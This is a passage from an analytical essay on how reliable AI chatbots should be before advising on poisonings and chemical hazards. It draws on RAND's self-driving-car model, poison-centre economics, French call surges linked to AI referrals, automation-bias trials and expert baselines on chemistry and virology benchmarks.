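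The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The Department is now analysing the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. techUK, a trade body, supports the standard but wants more guidance on what it requires. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining legislation. The standard is untried because the self-driving taxis that began carrying passengers in London in September have a safety driver at the wheel, and fully autonomous vehicles are not yet available on British roads, according to Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

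### What waiting costs in RAND's model

The best-known attempt to quantify the harm of waiting comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They found that in the long term, waiting never saved lives under any of the conditions they explored. At best the death tolls were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

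*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of RAND's 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of the miles that Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People trust them sooner, so the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

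The early policy wins for two reasons. It has a 20-year start, and the model assumes that automated cars learn from the miles they drive, so that early sales speed up the improvement. The result is less sweeping in the short term, where the early policy saved more lives in most scenarios but not all. Kalra also thinks a crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry, and concludes that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and says that this had no influence on the work.)

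Their permissive policy only requires beating the available alternative, since a car that drives 10% better than the average driver could still be worse than a careful one. Several things that make this policy work for cars are missing from hazard advice, and the biggest is the chance to learn from failures. A crash leaves a wrecked car and usually sensor data that engineers can study. Someone who follows bad advice about a spill may never connect the injury with the advice, and the conversation may be lost, as in the bromism case. Developers could therefore release a chatbot that answers a million hazard questions and learn very little about which answers hurt people. They can improve it with tests instead, but they can do that before releasing it.

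The comparison with human performance is also easier for cars. An automated car replaces a human driver, officials count road deaths, and the maker knows how far its cars have driven. The Department for Transport can cite research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. Nobody counts how many people act on wrong hazard advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

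Comparing a chatbot with an unaided guess assumes that the person was going to do something dangerous anyway, but chatbots may change what people attempt. RAND's model includes a similar effect, in which automated cars could change how much people travel. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unusual plan might have dropped the plan if there had been no chatbot to ask. The man with bromism might have found a salt substitute some other way, or he might have gone on eating salt.

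Finally, RAND analyzed when to put a product on sale, whereas chatbots are already in use. A developer can let a chatbot answer questions about stains but have it refer questions about swallowed chemicals to a specialist, and can change that division as test results come in. Kalra and Groves' main point still applies to each of those decisions, because withholding an answer also causes casualties, which are much less visible than those caused by a bad answer.

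### When there is nobody to ask

In medicine, the case for the lower standard begins with the shortage of doctors. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called this the "best available human" standard in *The Best Available Human Standard*, published on One Useful Thing in October 2023. The test is whether the best AI available in a particular place and moment would do better than the best human who is actually able to help. He writes that many people have no such human. He applied the standard cautiously, and thought that the AI systems of the time could not yet do health care well or safely.

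Isaac Kohane of Harvard makes a similar point about American primary care in Timmerman Report's *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes to Drive AI Into Clinical Practice* (2024), where he says that "there's literally no doctor to replace". But he wants nurse practitioners and physician assistants to fill the gap with AI's help. OpenNotes' *Resuscitating Primary Care*, by two doctors and two patients, reports that only 43% of American adults have a long-term relationship with a primary care clinician, and also recommends using AI to supplement clinicians.

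Others compare AI with the care patients now get. Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, judges AI against the current workflow, according to the newsletter The Bandwidth. She notes that clinicians sometimes make documentation errors about as often as the tools she is evaluating. Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla go much further in a 2026 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, arguing that AI already equals or exceeds doctors on several core tasks and that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, even those who use it. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?"*, calls the prediction bold and sees reason for caution in medicine's decades of trying to improve care by measuring it.

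None of these proponents is a toxicologist, and their argument is weaker for poisoning than for primary care. Where a poison centre answers the phone at any hour, people can call it instead of asking an AI, so the argument depends on how many would think to call.

### A thousand people with a hazard question

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people each have a hazard question, and that specialists are wrong 1% of the time, an AI system 3%, and people who guess 20%. If everyone uses the AI system, 30 people get a wrong answer, compared with 10 if everyone asks a specialist and 200 if everyone guesses.

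Suppose a regulator withholds the system, and 40% of the people guess while the rest reach a specialist. Of the 400 who guess, 80 are wrong, and of the 600 who reach a specialist, 6 get a wrong answer. The total of 86 is nearly three times as many as with the AI. But if only 5% guess, there are 10 wrong guesses and between 9 and 10 wrong answers from specialists, or about 20 in total, so withholding the system is better.

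The two policies are equal when the share of people who would guess is

g = (a − s)/(u − s),

where a, s and u are the error rates of the AI, the specialists and the unaided guessers. Here that is 0.02/0.19, or about 10.5%. The table gives the break-even share for other error rates, with specialists still wrong 1% of the time.

| AI error rate | Break-even share if guesses are wrong 20% of the time | Break-even share if guesses are wrong 10% of the time |
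|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 3% | 10.5% | 22.2% |
| 6% | 26.3% | 55.6% |

The top row shows the advantage of parity. If a system makes no more errors than the specialists, and no worse ones, nobody needs to know what people would have done without it. The further it falls short, the more the decision depends on the share of users who would otherwise have guessed. That share is very hard to measure, because people who don't ring for help leave no record, and what they tell a survey may not be what they would do with a coughing child in front of them. Researchers could get at least a rough estimate by checking whether calls to poison centres rise when a popular chatbot is out of service, and that would often be enough. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and guesses are wrong 20% of the time, a regulator needs to know only whether the share is nearer 5% or 40%.

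The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. When 40% would have guessed, the system reduces wrong answers among those 400 people from 80 to 12, but raises them from 6 to 18 among the 600 who would have reached a specialist. Self-driving cars raise a similar problem, because they could make roads safer on average but more dangerous for cyclists, for example. Under the Department for Transport's draft principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. A hazard standard could include a similar rule.

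Those 600 people are worse off only because the example sends everyone to the AI. If they had kept calling the specialist and only the people who would otherwise have guessed had used the system, there would have been 18 wrong answers in all, the fewest so far. The objection that a convenient chatbot draws people away from better help therefore depends partly on how many it draws away. In the case where only 5% would guess, the system prevents 8.5 wrong answers among those 50 people and adds one for every 50 people who switch to it from a specialist. It does more harm than good only if more than 425 of the other 950 people switch, or about 45%.

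Switching on that scale is quite possible, since a chatbot is quicker and less embarrassing than a telephone call. If the chatbot gave the poison centre's number first, probably fewer people would skip the call because the chatbot is more convenient. One Useful Thing raises the longer-term worry that people may grow so used to AI that they ignore expert advice when they do get it.

These counts don't weight errors by severity. If the AI's mistakes were on average three times as harmful as everyone else's, its 30 errors would weigh as much as 90 ordinary ones, and withholding the AI would be slightly better even with 40% guessing.

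The standard of beating the available alternative also gets easier to meet as human services get worse, which makes it a bad long-term target. If a poison centre closes and its callers start to guess, a chatbot that failed the standard may pass it without having improved. The standard is still right for advising someone with a spill that evening, who is better off using the chatbot than guessing. Requiring the chatbot to match a competent expert avoids the long-term problem, provided that the expert baseline stays fixed.

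### When to believe the machine over an expert

The example assumes that people do what they are told. In practice they also have their own opinions, and sometimes an expert's, and must decide which to believe. Lange considers *AI preemptionism*, the view that when an AI system is a recognised authority on a subject, its output should replace the user's own reasons. He prefers the *total evidence* view, which treats the output as one reason among others.

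The argument for letting an authority's judgement replace one's own reasons is the authority's track record. If an AI is wrong on 3% of yes-or-no questions and a householder on 20%, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 22% of the questions, and the AI will be right in 89% of those disagreements. A householder who always follows the AI will be wrong 3% of the time, while one who sides with their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements will be wrong 11.5% of the time.

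Lange replies that even a very good authority may lack a reason the user has. A strong record can make this more dangerous, because users may assume the system has already taken their reasons into account. He also objects that many AI systems give a verdict without the kind of reasons a human expert could offer, so users who discard their own reasoning have nothing to replace it with.

His own rule is to defer by default to a system with an established advantage, and to withhold or revisit that deference in four circumstances:

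- the question is outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

On an ordinary question, then, both views give the same advice, which is to follow the system. They differ over the exceptions.

The exception for disagreement between authorities depends on whether the AI is as reliable as a specialist. If a specialist is wrong 1% of the time and the AI 3%, again on yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the specialist will be right in about three-quarters of their disagreements, and the user should normally follow the specialist. If both are wrong 1% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, and it is sensible to get a third opinion, or to take the safer course if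 there is no time.

The exception for overlooked reasons is the most useful one for hazard questions, but also the hardest for users to apply. Lange suggests that the user can give the system the missing fact and ask again, which takes seconds, but the user has to realise that the fact matters. The man with bromism knew that he was going to eat the substitute, and if he left that out of his question, he presumably didn't see its importance. Someone who can apply this exception reliably already has some of an expert's knowledge. A chatbot that asks for the missing fact would remove some of this burden.

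Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference by default. To qualify, they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. The nearest examples he gives are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation and that doctors can second-guess. A general chatbot isn't limited to one domain, so a householder can't easily tell when a question falls outside the areas where it is reliable.

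This is a much stricter standard than Mollick's, but both can apply. A person alone with a spill may reasonably act on a source that does not qualify as an authority, because the only alternative is a guess, but would be wrong to treat that source as final once a specialist is on the phone. Lange also worries that specialists who routinely pass on an AI system's answers may lose the ability to notice when one is wrong, and that a caller seeking an independent opinion will hear the chatbot's answer again.

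## The case for leaving the decision to a human specialist

American poison centres, the telephone services that advise on poisonings, argue that a chatbot should not decide what to do about an exposure. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, says in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure". The risk depends on the person's age and weight, the dose, the timing and the exact product. He thinks the hotline's specialists should weigh these factors, so a chatbot should refer the case to them.

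### Why an exposure is not a quiz question

Test questions usually contain every fact needed for the answer, but a worried parent's question often leaves some out. Drummond, in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, gives the example of her iron supplement, which is safe for her but would be "a whole different story" if her three-year-old took it. Anyone judging the danger has to find out who swallowed the tablet. A system could therefore score almost perfectly on complete questions and still be unsafe with incomplete ones. The situation can also change after the conversation ends. A specialist rings back to check, while a chatbot normally waits for the user to write again.

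Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a case from the New Jersey Poison Control Center in which a 32-year-old pregnant woman accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform offered no diagnosis or treatment and told her to ring the national Poison Help line. Within minutes she was talking to specialists, who considered the medicine, her stage of pregnancy and other details before advising her. Diane Calello, the centre's director, says the platform recognised that it couldn't provide the personal assessment the woman needed. That may give the platform too much credit, because a system that referred every question about medicines would have given the same reply. A single case chosen by a poison centre also can't show how often chatbots refer people to specialists.

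A chatbot can ask for someone's age and weight, which weakens the centres' claim that it "can't". Drummond, who writes for the hospital system that runs Virginia's Blue Ridge Poison Center, says some models ask whether the patient is a child, but not reliably. Testers can measure how often models ask, and the rate may change with the next model.

The national organisation, America's Poison Centers, has also accepted some automated advice. Poison Help's *AI Medical Diagnosis*, published about a year after ChatGPT became widely available, warns that AI is no substitute for a poison expert. It then recommends the organisation's own online tool, in which an algorithm gives immediate recommendations based on the user's details and the substance. Experts write, review and update those recommendations. The organisation therefore objects mainly to software whose answers no expert has checked, which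 is easier to defend than insisting that a person handle every case.

### How a poison centre works

The United States has 53 accredited poison centres, which together cover every state and territory through one free number, day and night. According to a RAND study, *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026), most of the certified specialists who answer calls are nurses or pharmacists with training in toxicology, and they must pass an examination run by America's Poison Centers. Doctors and toxicologists also handle cases. To keep its accreditation, a centre must answer calls, monitor the quality of its work, train other health workers and contribute to a national database.

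In 2023 the centres handled 2.4 million enquiries, about 86% of them about a person who had been exposed to something. Specialists managed two-thirds of those exposures without sending anyone to a health care facility. About 30% of the exposure cases came from hospitals and other health care providers, so the person asking was often a professional.

At seven centres that supplied detailed figures, the first call about an exposure lasted 10.8 minutes on average, and the centres made an average of 1.6 follow-ups. Following up lets a specialist correct the advice if the patient gets worse, and lets the centre learn how the case ended, which chatbot developers rarely find out.

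The database collects these cases with a median delay of about five minutes. In one month of 2012, it recorded 485 cases of children exposed to laundry detergent pods. Federal investigators looked into the problem, and the largest American manufacturer made its containers harder to open. If the children's parents had all asked chatbots instead, the pattern might have gone unnoticed because each case would have been in a separate conversation.

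### What RAND found the centres to be worth

America's Poison Centers paid for the RAND study. Metz and colleagues surveyed the centres in 2025, with responses covering 46 of the 53, and held 12 interviews. They took most of their estimates of the centres' effects from earlier research. To value each benefit, they multiplied the number of cases by the effect of the centre's involvement and by a dollar value. For example, they estimated that 45% of the people whom specialists helped outside a health care facility would otherwise have gone to an emergency department. At $1,336 a visit, avoiding these visits saves an estimated $825 million a year.

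| Benefit | Estimated value per year (millions of 2024 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Avoided medical care | 1,528 |
| Lower costs from shorter hospital stays | 725 |
| Deaths prevented by doctors who trained at the centres | 574 |
| Productive time saved | 239 |
| Total | 3,066 |

The centres spent about $183 million, so Metz and colleagues estimated a return of $16.77 for every dollar. Other assumptions gave returns from about $13 to $29. The low figure leaves out health care savings from shorter hospital stays, for which the evidence is mixed. The high figure relies on a 1990s survey of what households would pay for the service.

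Some of these estimates are uncertain. The 45% is an average of nine surveys with results from 22% to 70%. The surveys relied on what callers said they would have done. Many of the earlier studies had authors with ties to organisations that have a stake in the result. The only study Metz and colleagues found on whether consulting a centre reduces deaths showed no statistically significant effect, though it covered one state and was imprecise. The table therefore counts only deaths prevented through training.

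Without expert advice, most callers in the surveys would apparently have gone to hospital or rung another health care provider, so for them the centre mainly prevents wasted trips. But the surveys included only people who had called, and those who never think of calling may be the most likely to guess what to do.

RAND also didn't measure how often specialists' advice is right, or compare it with a chatbot's. UVA Health's *Why Poison Centers*, a press release for the Virginia centre, states that calling is faster and safer than using AI, but gives no data for either claim. It describes the whole $3.1 billion as medical costs saved by dealing with problems at home, although avoided care accounts for only half of it. The centres have a financial interest in making their case forcefully. Inflation-adjusted funding for their essential work fell from $190 million in 2011 to $175 million in 2024,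 and requests for information have dropped sharply, possibly because people now look things up online. This interest doesn't make them wrong about exposures, but their claims about AI need independent tests.

### What a good handover requires

Even a chatbot that leaves the decision to a specialist has several things to get right before the specialist answers.

An AI system has to recognise an emergency. Rutgers tells people to call 911 if someone has trouble breathing, is difficult to wake or is having a seizure. Testers could write pairs of messages that differ only in one such sign, sometimes mentioned in passing or described in everyday words. They should count missed emergencies and false alarms separately, so that cautious answers about trivial exposures can't offset missed emergencies in a combined score.

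The user may also need to act immediately, such as by leaving a room full of fumes. The first steps in the answer should be safe even if the user has misidentified the product. For each type of exposure, specialists could list the steps an answer must include, their order, and the steps that would do harm. An answer that includes a harmful step should fail, even if the rest is correct.

The chatbot then has to name the right service. An American number is no use in France, and a laboratory worker may need the site's emergency team first. Testers should ask from different countries and in different languages, then call the numbers they are given at the times when users would call.

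Finally, the answer must not delay the call, and its layout matters as much as its wording. HotNews.ro's *Google, acuzat că pune utilizatorii în pericol* reports a Guardian investigation of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The investigation found that safety warnings on medical summaries appeared only after the user pressed "Show more", at the end and in smaller, paler type. Google replied that the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical help when appropriate. A hurried reader might miss a warning that someone marking the full text would find. A better test would give volunteers the product on a phone and measure how long they take to start dialling.

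The test should continue after the first reply. Smollin says that chatbots often begin with good advice and become unsafe when a user keeps asking in different ways. Testers could play someone who is embarrassed to call, and check that the chatbot still recommends calling after their third attempt to change its advice.

A chatbot can also save a specialist time by collecting facts. Narcity's *Info-Santé 811 lance un outil IA pour t'éviter d'attendre des heures* describes a pilot on Quebec's nurse-staffed health line. Callers answer questions online, an AI system summarises their answers, and a nurse rings back and makes every clinical decision. In the first month, the average time to handle a call at the participating centres fell 23%, from 29 minutes 38 seconds to 22 minutes 49 seconds, according to the agency running the pilot. But users spent nearly 11 minutes with the assistant, more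 than the nurses saved. That is reasonable when the direct line has a 91-minute wait, as it did on 1 November. For a poisoning, the chatbot should tell the user to call first and suggest finding the container while the phone rings.

### When chatbots refer too many people

In France, too many referrals have become a problem for specialists. Google launched AI Overviews there on 23 July 2026. Tahiti Infos' *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026), an AFP news report, says that in July and August calls to poison centres rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140%. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, says that in at least half of calls people mention consulting Google, ChatGPT or a similar service. Some apologise for ringing about something that seemed harmless until an AI answer frightened them and gave them the number.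 Callers have asked about yoghurt a day past its date and a salad that had a slug in it.

The evidence that AI caused the rise in calls is the timing and what callers say, and nobody has published a comparison that rules out other causes. Not all the calls were trivial, either. Clubic's *Les appels aux centres antipoison ont doublé et l'IA est en cause* mentions a patient who wanted to know whether to stop taking a mood stabiliser. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without AI, and the consequences could be serious. The Marseille centre gets 40 calls an hour in the evening, on the same line that emergency doctors use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. Cybernews' *Google AI is flooding French poison control centers with panic calls* reports that reassuring one caller can take at least ten minutes. At ten minutes each, 40 calls an hour would keep nearly seven people busy without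 a break.

The French centres have asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year, and some have asked AI companies to stop referring people by default. Thomas Lefèvre, a doctor and AI researcher, expects the companies to keep referring people because a referral protects them from blame.

The California service would send much the same questions to its own line. Its rule of thumb is that anyone whose question begins "Is this toxic?" should call first. A chatbot that followed this rule would refer the person with the yoghurt. To avoid that needless call, it would have to judge that the yoghurt was harmless. So even if specialists make the decision, the chatbot must still decide who needs a specialist, and a mistake could leave a poisoned person at home. A handover test should include many harmless questions and count the needless referrals, since each may delay someone else's call.

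### People who can't or won't call

The American poison line is always open, but specialist help isn't equally close everywhere. Clubic's *Une IA médicale dédiée ?* reports OpenAI figures showing that seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. People who live more than 30 minutes from a hospital are among the heaviest users. A poison line would help many of them with a poisoning question, but it would be less useful to a laboratory worker who hasn't been exposed to anything and is planning a task after the safety officer has gone home.

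Other people could call a poison centre but don't want to. Drummond says that some prefer AI because it seems anonymous, especially if they have taken illegal drugs. She replies that poison centres are confidential, whereas companies may store chatbot conversations and courts can demand them. Smollin's service adds that many people wrongly believe a call automatically leads to an emergency room visit. A chatbot could briefly correct both beliefs.

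Text messages might reach some people who won't telephone, but only seven of the 46 centres in RAND's survey had a text or live chat service, and these accounted for less than 1% of their enquiries. If someone refuses every form of contact, a chatbot that only repeats the phone number has in effect abstained. It would do better to give the safest advice it can, list the signs that an ambulance is needed, and keep recommending the call.

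### Specialists who agree with the machine

Sending a case to a specialist protects the caller only if the specialist can still disagree with the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the experimenters inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

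Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

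Only half of the second group's cases contained errors. If those doctors did as well as the others on the remaining cases, the adjusted drop was about 37 points on the flawed cases. They would still have got more than half of the flawed cases right, so they weren't simply copying. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without it.

Suppose that an AI system is wrong 3% of the time, a specialist working alone is wrong 1% of the time, and a specialist reviewing the system's answers misses 37% of its mistakes. By this rough calculation, about 1.1% of callers would receive wrong advice, even if the system's correct answers prevented all the specialist's own errors. The review would cut the AI's error rate by nearly two-thirds, but callers would do about as well with the specialist alone. Poison specialists may be harder to mislead than these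 doctors were, since they deal with exposures all day and can question the caller.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. A chatbot referring a poisoning case to a specialist should therefore pass on the product, the time of exposure, and the patient's age and weight, but withhold its own opinion until the specialist has formed one. The specialist should also check those facts with the caller, in case the chatbot left one out.

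## How reliable human experts are and who can mark the answers

The examples so far have assumed that a specialist is wrong 1% of the time. That figure is invented, and measured error rates are much higher. On the four published chemistry and biology tests compared below, experts scored between 22% and 79%. A requirement that AI be "more reliable than experts" therefore means little unless it specifies which experts, which questions, and which reference works the experts can use.

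### What the published baselines measure

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives an expert baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives baselines for two tests on faulty laboratory protocols and for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The chemistry part of WMDP has 408 questions. The latest virology score in the table comes from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built the Virology Capabilities Test.

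| Test | Task | Who set the baseline | Expert score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem | Virologists with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any source except AI and colleagues | 22.2% | 52.0% (pre-release GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| WMDP, chemistry part | Multiple choice | Two experts with no outside sources | 43.3% | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, mid-2025) |
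| BioLP-Bench | Find the error that would make a protocol fail | People with at least a relevant bachelor's degree and laboratory experience | 38.4% | 45.1% (o4-mini, mid-2025) |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the remedy for a failed protocol from a list | Human experts | 79.0% | 76.9% (DeepSeek-R1, mid-2025) |

The virologists scored only 22.2% under a harsh marking rule. Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and one misjudged statement loses the whole question. If every question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly with probability q would get the question right with probability q⁷. A score of 22.2% would then mean judging about 81% of statements correctly. Novices who had only the internet scored 5.1%, which corresponds to about 65% of statements, and the GPT-5.5 version scored 52.0%, which corresponds to about 91%. So the model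 more than doubled the experts' score by making roughly half as many mistakes. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whose advice to take.

The model's lead is nevertheless real, and it is recent. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) notes that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, only matched the median virologist. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 version beat every expert who took the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports the same 52% score for another model, Beam, which tied for third place among 13 models. It puts the expert baseline at 21.1%, slightly lower than Zhang and colleagues do. But rankings against individual experts are unreliable when some of them have answered very few questions. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions, and on another of its tests, the one expert who outscored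 the model had answered just two.

The WMDP chemistry figure of 43.3%, which Shanghai AI Lab took from a 2025 RAND paper, is a weaker baseline because it rests on two people working from memory. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so people who guess whenever they don't know the answer would score 43.3% by knowing about a quarter of the answers. Even a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7b, scored 53.7%, and four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 64.6% and 76.5%. These results show that models recall specialised chemistry better than two unaided people did, but not how a model would compare with a chemist using a database, as poison specialists do.

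The two protocol tests show how much the form of a question can matter. Both cover problems in laboratory protocols, but experts scored 79.0% when they could choose from a list and 38.4% when they had to find the error themselves. Different people took the two tests, so format may not explain the whole gap. The meaning of "expert" also varies. Shanghai AI Lab writes that models now outperform "experienced laboratory experts" on BioLP-Bench, but people needed only a bachelor's degree and some hands-on work to count as experts.

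ChemBench comes closer to testing hazard advice because 675 of its more than 2,700 chemistry questions are about toxicity and safety. The best of the 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested in mid-2025 scored 47.7% on those 675, while the best score on the WMDP chemistry questions was 79.4%. Models have improved since, and the safety questions may be harder. But beating experts on one chemistry test does not guarantee a good score on another, even when both are about dangerous substances.

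### Inside and outside a specialty

The best evidence on specialty comes from *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which is not about hazards. It uses multiple-choice questions on why a molecule or reaction behaves as it does. Eight chemists answered 600 of them and averaged 73.3%, with individual scores from 68.3% to 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%, which is above the chemists' average but below the highest individual score.

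One of the eight, a professor with over 15 years in organic and medicinal chemistry, also marked which questions fell outside his field. He scored 94.1% on the 340 questions inside it and 42.3% on the 260 outside it. GPT-5.4 scored 70.6% and 84.6% on the same two sets. Its overall score was higher than his, at 76.7% to 71.7%, but it scored 23.5 percentage points lower on the questions in his field.

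The winner depends on the mix of questions. If x is the share of questions in his field, the two tie when

94.1x + 42.3(1 − x) = 70.6x + 84.6(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.64. In this test x was 0.57. With a slightly different selection of papers, the same professor would have beaten the same model. (The split may exaggerate the difference, because he classified the questions while answering them, and a question that stumps someone can easily feel like somebody else's subject.)

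A hazard test could use either of two expert baselines. Each expert could answer whatever questions come in, as a poison specialist does on a night shift, or each question could go to someone who works on that kind of hazard. The first baseline resembles the help a householder can get. The second is a better comparison for a laboratory that has its own specialists, and is much harder to beat. Anyone who claims that an AI matches experts should say which baseline they mean.

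### A poison centre and two online tools

*How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*, by Chary, Reid and Litovitz, also provides a baseline from real poisoning cases. Toxicologists entered the details of past cases into two online tools, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp, the one America's Poison Centers recommends. Neither is a chatbot. Chary and colleagues started with 1,274 cases from one site and removed 474, including those that involved self-harm, pregnancy or several substances. The remaining 800 were low-risk exposures, 44% of them in children under six.

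| Advice | Call centre | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 740 | 499 | 138 |
| Go to hospital | 60 | 14 | 0 |
| Call the poison centre | not applicable | 287 | 662 |

Chary and colleagues apparently counted a referral to the poison centre as matching a referral to hospital, since their statistics fit the counts only if they did. On that basis, webPOISONCONTROL disagreed with the call centre in 247 cases (31%), and was more cautious in 244 of them and less cautious in 3. PoisonHelp disagreed in 604 cases (76%) and was more cautious in all but one. PoisonHelp doesn't ask how much of the substance the person took, which probably explains many of its referrals.

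Most of these disagreements are abstentions. When webPOISONCONTROL did recommend home or hospital, its advice matched the call centre's in 501 of 513 cases. PoisonHelp's matched in 137 of 138. This high agreement came with 603 referrals of people whom the call centre told to stay at home.

Raw agreement can also flatter a useless tool. One that told everybody to stay at home would have matched the call centre in 92.5% of these cases, far more than either real tool, while missing every person who needed a hospital. Statisticians therefore correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, is

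κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For webPOISONCONTROL, observed agreement was 69.1% and the agreement expected by chance was 60.5%, so kappa is 0.22. Kappa is 0.03 for PoisonHelp and zero for the tool that always answers "stay at home". Kappa still counts a needless call and a missed poisoning as equal mistakes, so a hazard test should also report the direction of the errors.

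The errors in the dangerous direction were few and mild. Chary and colleagues reviewed the three cases in which the call centre sent someone to hospital and webPOISONCONTROL did not. They concluded that the call centre had been overcautious in two of them, and that the third person needed a non-urgent psychiatric evaluation. PoisonHelp's one such case involved a toddler who had swallowed an object and went home after an X-ray.

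This is reassuring about mild cases, but the researchers had removed most of the serious ones, so it can't show how the tools handle those. A frightened parent may also enter the details less accurately than a toxicologist. The researchers weren't neutral either, because webPOISONCONTROL's *Our research* lists the comparison among its own works. The same page summarises an earlier study of 9,256 online cases with no reported deaths or major harm, but only 31.2% of the cases that the tool sent home had automated follow-up, so the outcomes of most of them are unknown.

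### When the answer key is wrong

If Chary and colleagues were right that two of the poison centre's referrals were overcautious, a tester who marked the tools against the centre's advice would have taken points from webPOISONCONTROL for giving better advice.

Errors in the answer key limit what a test can prove. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 97%, and a system that has learned the same mistakes scores 100%. Testers could not use such a key to check that a system is right 99% of the time. Shared mistakes are a serious problem for hazard questions, because models learn from many of the documents that a tester would consult. Safety data sheets and product labels are convenient sources for a key, but suppliers write them, and they can be incomplete. For example, an answer without a warning would have received full marks under a key copied from the old labels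 on bromide remedies.

Chen and colleagues show one way to check an answer key. They took each correct answer from a published paper and had the eight chemists answer each question before seeing the paper. At least five of the eight chose the paper's answer on 94.0% of the questions. On 414 questions, two or three chemists chose a wrong answer. If a question had a second valid answer, those chemists should have converged on it, but on 77.5% of the 414 they chose different wrong options from one another, which suggests that they had made separate mistakes. For hazard questions, the same procedure would identify the reference answers that most specialists reject, which someone could then recheck against the evidence.

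An accurate answer key can also give credit for the wrong behaviour. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular tests of AI agents, seven of which had flawed tasks. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. A hazard test containing only serious exposures would have the same flaw, because a chatbot that answered every question with the poison centre's number would pass.

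### Marking answers that the markers could not have given

Cai thinks testing models beyond the level of human experts will require new tools. The organic chemist's results show the difficulty that would have arisen if he had marked GPT-5.4 by comparing its answers with his own.

| | In his field | Outside his field |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from GPT-5.4 | 240 | 220 |
| Right answers that he would have marked wrong | 10 | 120 |
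| Wrong answers from GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong answers where he knew the right one | 90 | 10 |

The expert would have been good at marking a system less accurate than himself in his own field. In other fields, he would have rejected more than half of the model's correct answers and known the right answer to only a quarter of the questions it got wrong. Overall, he would have scored the model between 55% and 62%, when its actual score was 76.7%.

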